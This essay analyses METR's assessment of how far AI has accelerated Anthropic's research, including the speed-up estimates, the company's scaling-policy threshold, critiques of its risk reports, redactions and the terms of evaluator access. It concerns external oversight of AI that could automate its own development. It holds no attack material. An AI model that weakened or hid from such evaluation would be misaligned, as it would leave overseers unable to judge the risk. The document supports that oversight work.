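The speed-up is a ratio, so a slow starting period can inflate it. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20. The speed-up is then 2. If earlier tests missed some of the progress and the true earlier figure was 14, the speed-up is only about 1.4. METR considers this a possible explanation for why the estimate is lower when it covers all developers' models. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trains its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the lower estimate may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

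AECI could overstate or understate how much models affect real work. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, includes the concern that AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and evidence that it has sometimes risen more slowly than models' effects in the world. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do on messy research, but he left Anthropic largely out of his comparison because it had published less detailed data on internal use than OpenAI or Google. His objection is therefore untested at Anthropic, the company METR examined.

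Still, METR was probably not hoping for this finding, and according to Zvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR had reasoned that progress usually gets harder and depends on growth in computing power, so a large speed-up would need a remarkable increase in something else. The team did not fully agree on the result, though most of those who worked on the project accepted a figure of about 2.

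### What the unreleased models added

The *system card* for Haiku 5.5, the technical report Anthropic published with that model, gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR got 1.9, mainly because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which places internal progress on the same timeline as public releases. The internal date is also more relevant to this risk than the release date, because a model can start helping to build its successor long before customers see it.

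Leaving out unreleased models biases the measured speed of progress only when the delay between internal use and public release changes. If Anthropic released every model two months after its staff got it, public scores would lag by two months but rise at the same rate. Suppose instead that internal scores rise by 2 points a month, and over a year the delay grows from two months to four. Outsiders would see only ten months of progress in those 12 months, 20 points instead of 24, and would underestimate the speed by a sixth. A company that held back a model for safety reasons would therefore appear to be progressing more slowly at a time when it had safety concerns.

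The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty around either figure. The unreleased models affect the shape of the curve more. Zvi writes that scores kept rising quickly after the Mythos models, which makes it hard to maintain that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, as one could argue from public models alone. A committee whose data stop at the last release could easily mistake a jump for a lasting change of pace, or the reverse, and the two call for different responses.

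### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The evidence is largely circumstantial. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR also thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

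If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Overall progress would have reached a threshold of 2, while AI's contribution would be just below it. Whoever writes such a threshold should specify which of the two it refers to.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone, though they saw "signs of life" for more autonomous work. The headline figure in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index counts only work that Claude leads, so it misses the gain when a researcher gets twice as much done with an assistant but stays in charge.

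### Anthropic's threshold and its own reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year, as a threshold for AI R&D. Before METR's assessment, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's system cards and *risk reports* to judge how close the company was to that threshold. Risk reports are periodic documents in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable.

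#### The February report

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

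A small sample is particularly weak evidence that something is absent. If 15 people (an invented number) all answered no to a question, up to 18% of the staff could still think the answer was yes, at 95% confidence. With so few people, one miscounted answer also makes a visible difference.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are much stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated a field might well keep quiet about it.

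METR's other criticism, which proved more important, was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR found in the autumn that this had happened, and an indicator of full automation could have stayed at zero the whole time.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report also relied substantially on other evidence readers could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Correcting the survey therefore did little to help outsiders check the report's conclusion.

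#### The August report

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version that METR also read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

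That difference is larger than it looks. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented value) and was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not close to zero. Readers of the public report got a "no" when "we can't tell" would have been more accurate.

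METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the autumn assessment. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but she did not present this as METR's view.

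A threshold needs a rule for estimates that fall close to it. Anthropic could, for example, treat the threshold as crossed unless it is 90% confident that it hasn't been. An early warning should come before certainty, so the rule shouldn't require clear proof that the threshold has been crossed.

The indicator also needs a fixed baseline period. Anthropic's policy has used the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. As an invented example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 13 in the second, METR's figure of 1.9 times would mean about 25 points a year now, or 2.5 times the older pace. Progress would then have more than doubled against Anthropic's baseline but fallen just short of doubling against METR's.

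#### Three figures that do not make a series

The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Outsiders then had three figures published within a few months, including "not yet 2" in August and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, but they can't tell from these whether the pace was rising. The August figure is an upper limit, the Opus figure is a lower limit, and the Haiku figure is an estimate, so a constant speed-up of 1.7 would fit all three. If Anthropic had reported the same kind of estimate each time, with its range and the date of the newest model it included, readers could have begun to track a trend.

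### What readers have to take on trust

The public assessment argues mostly from AECI, but METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic removed. Readers of the public version have an index with a wide range, some surveys that METR itself distrusts, and METR's assurance that the removed evidence supports the same conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

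METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this finding. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, other specialists can't check whether METR missed something.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to quantify exactly. In ETV Bharat's copy of his statement, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and says Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons. He is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so he helps apply the policy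 whose threshold is in question.

His concern about giving rivals a roadmap applies less to a growth rate, from which a rival could learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, unless someone leaked it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator has no agreed procedure to follow and certify. People can rely on an accountant's signature because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books. METR had no such rules for reaching its figure of 80%, and another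 team with the same access might have arrived at 50%.

Readers must also take METR's independence on trust. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these facts, but disclosure doesn't remove the pressure from the next assessment.

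Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have measured a split close to the figure Anthropic chose to publish in September because outsiders could verify it. The 6% share for safety therefore still depends on the company's own account.

#### Different terms for the next assessment

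Readers cannot tell how a company will use a right to redact just from knowing that it has one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had far less sensitive material to disclose. A company may want to remove more when an evaluator has seen more, so the share of a review that gets published is a poor measure of how open the company has been.

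On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced new terms for METR's later work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, including SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

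These terms would make it easier for METR to repeat the assessment, which it has to do for the speed-up to become an indicator. A second reading in 2027 would be comparable only if METR kept the same starting period, dated unreleased models the same way and saved the October version of AECI. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so any replacements would also have to overlap with them soon.
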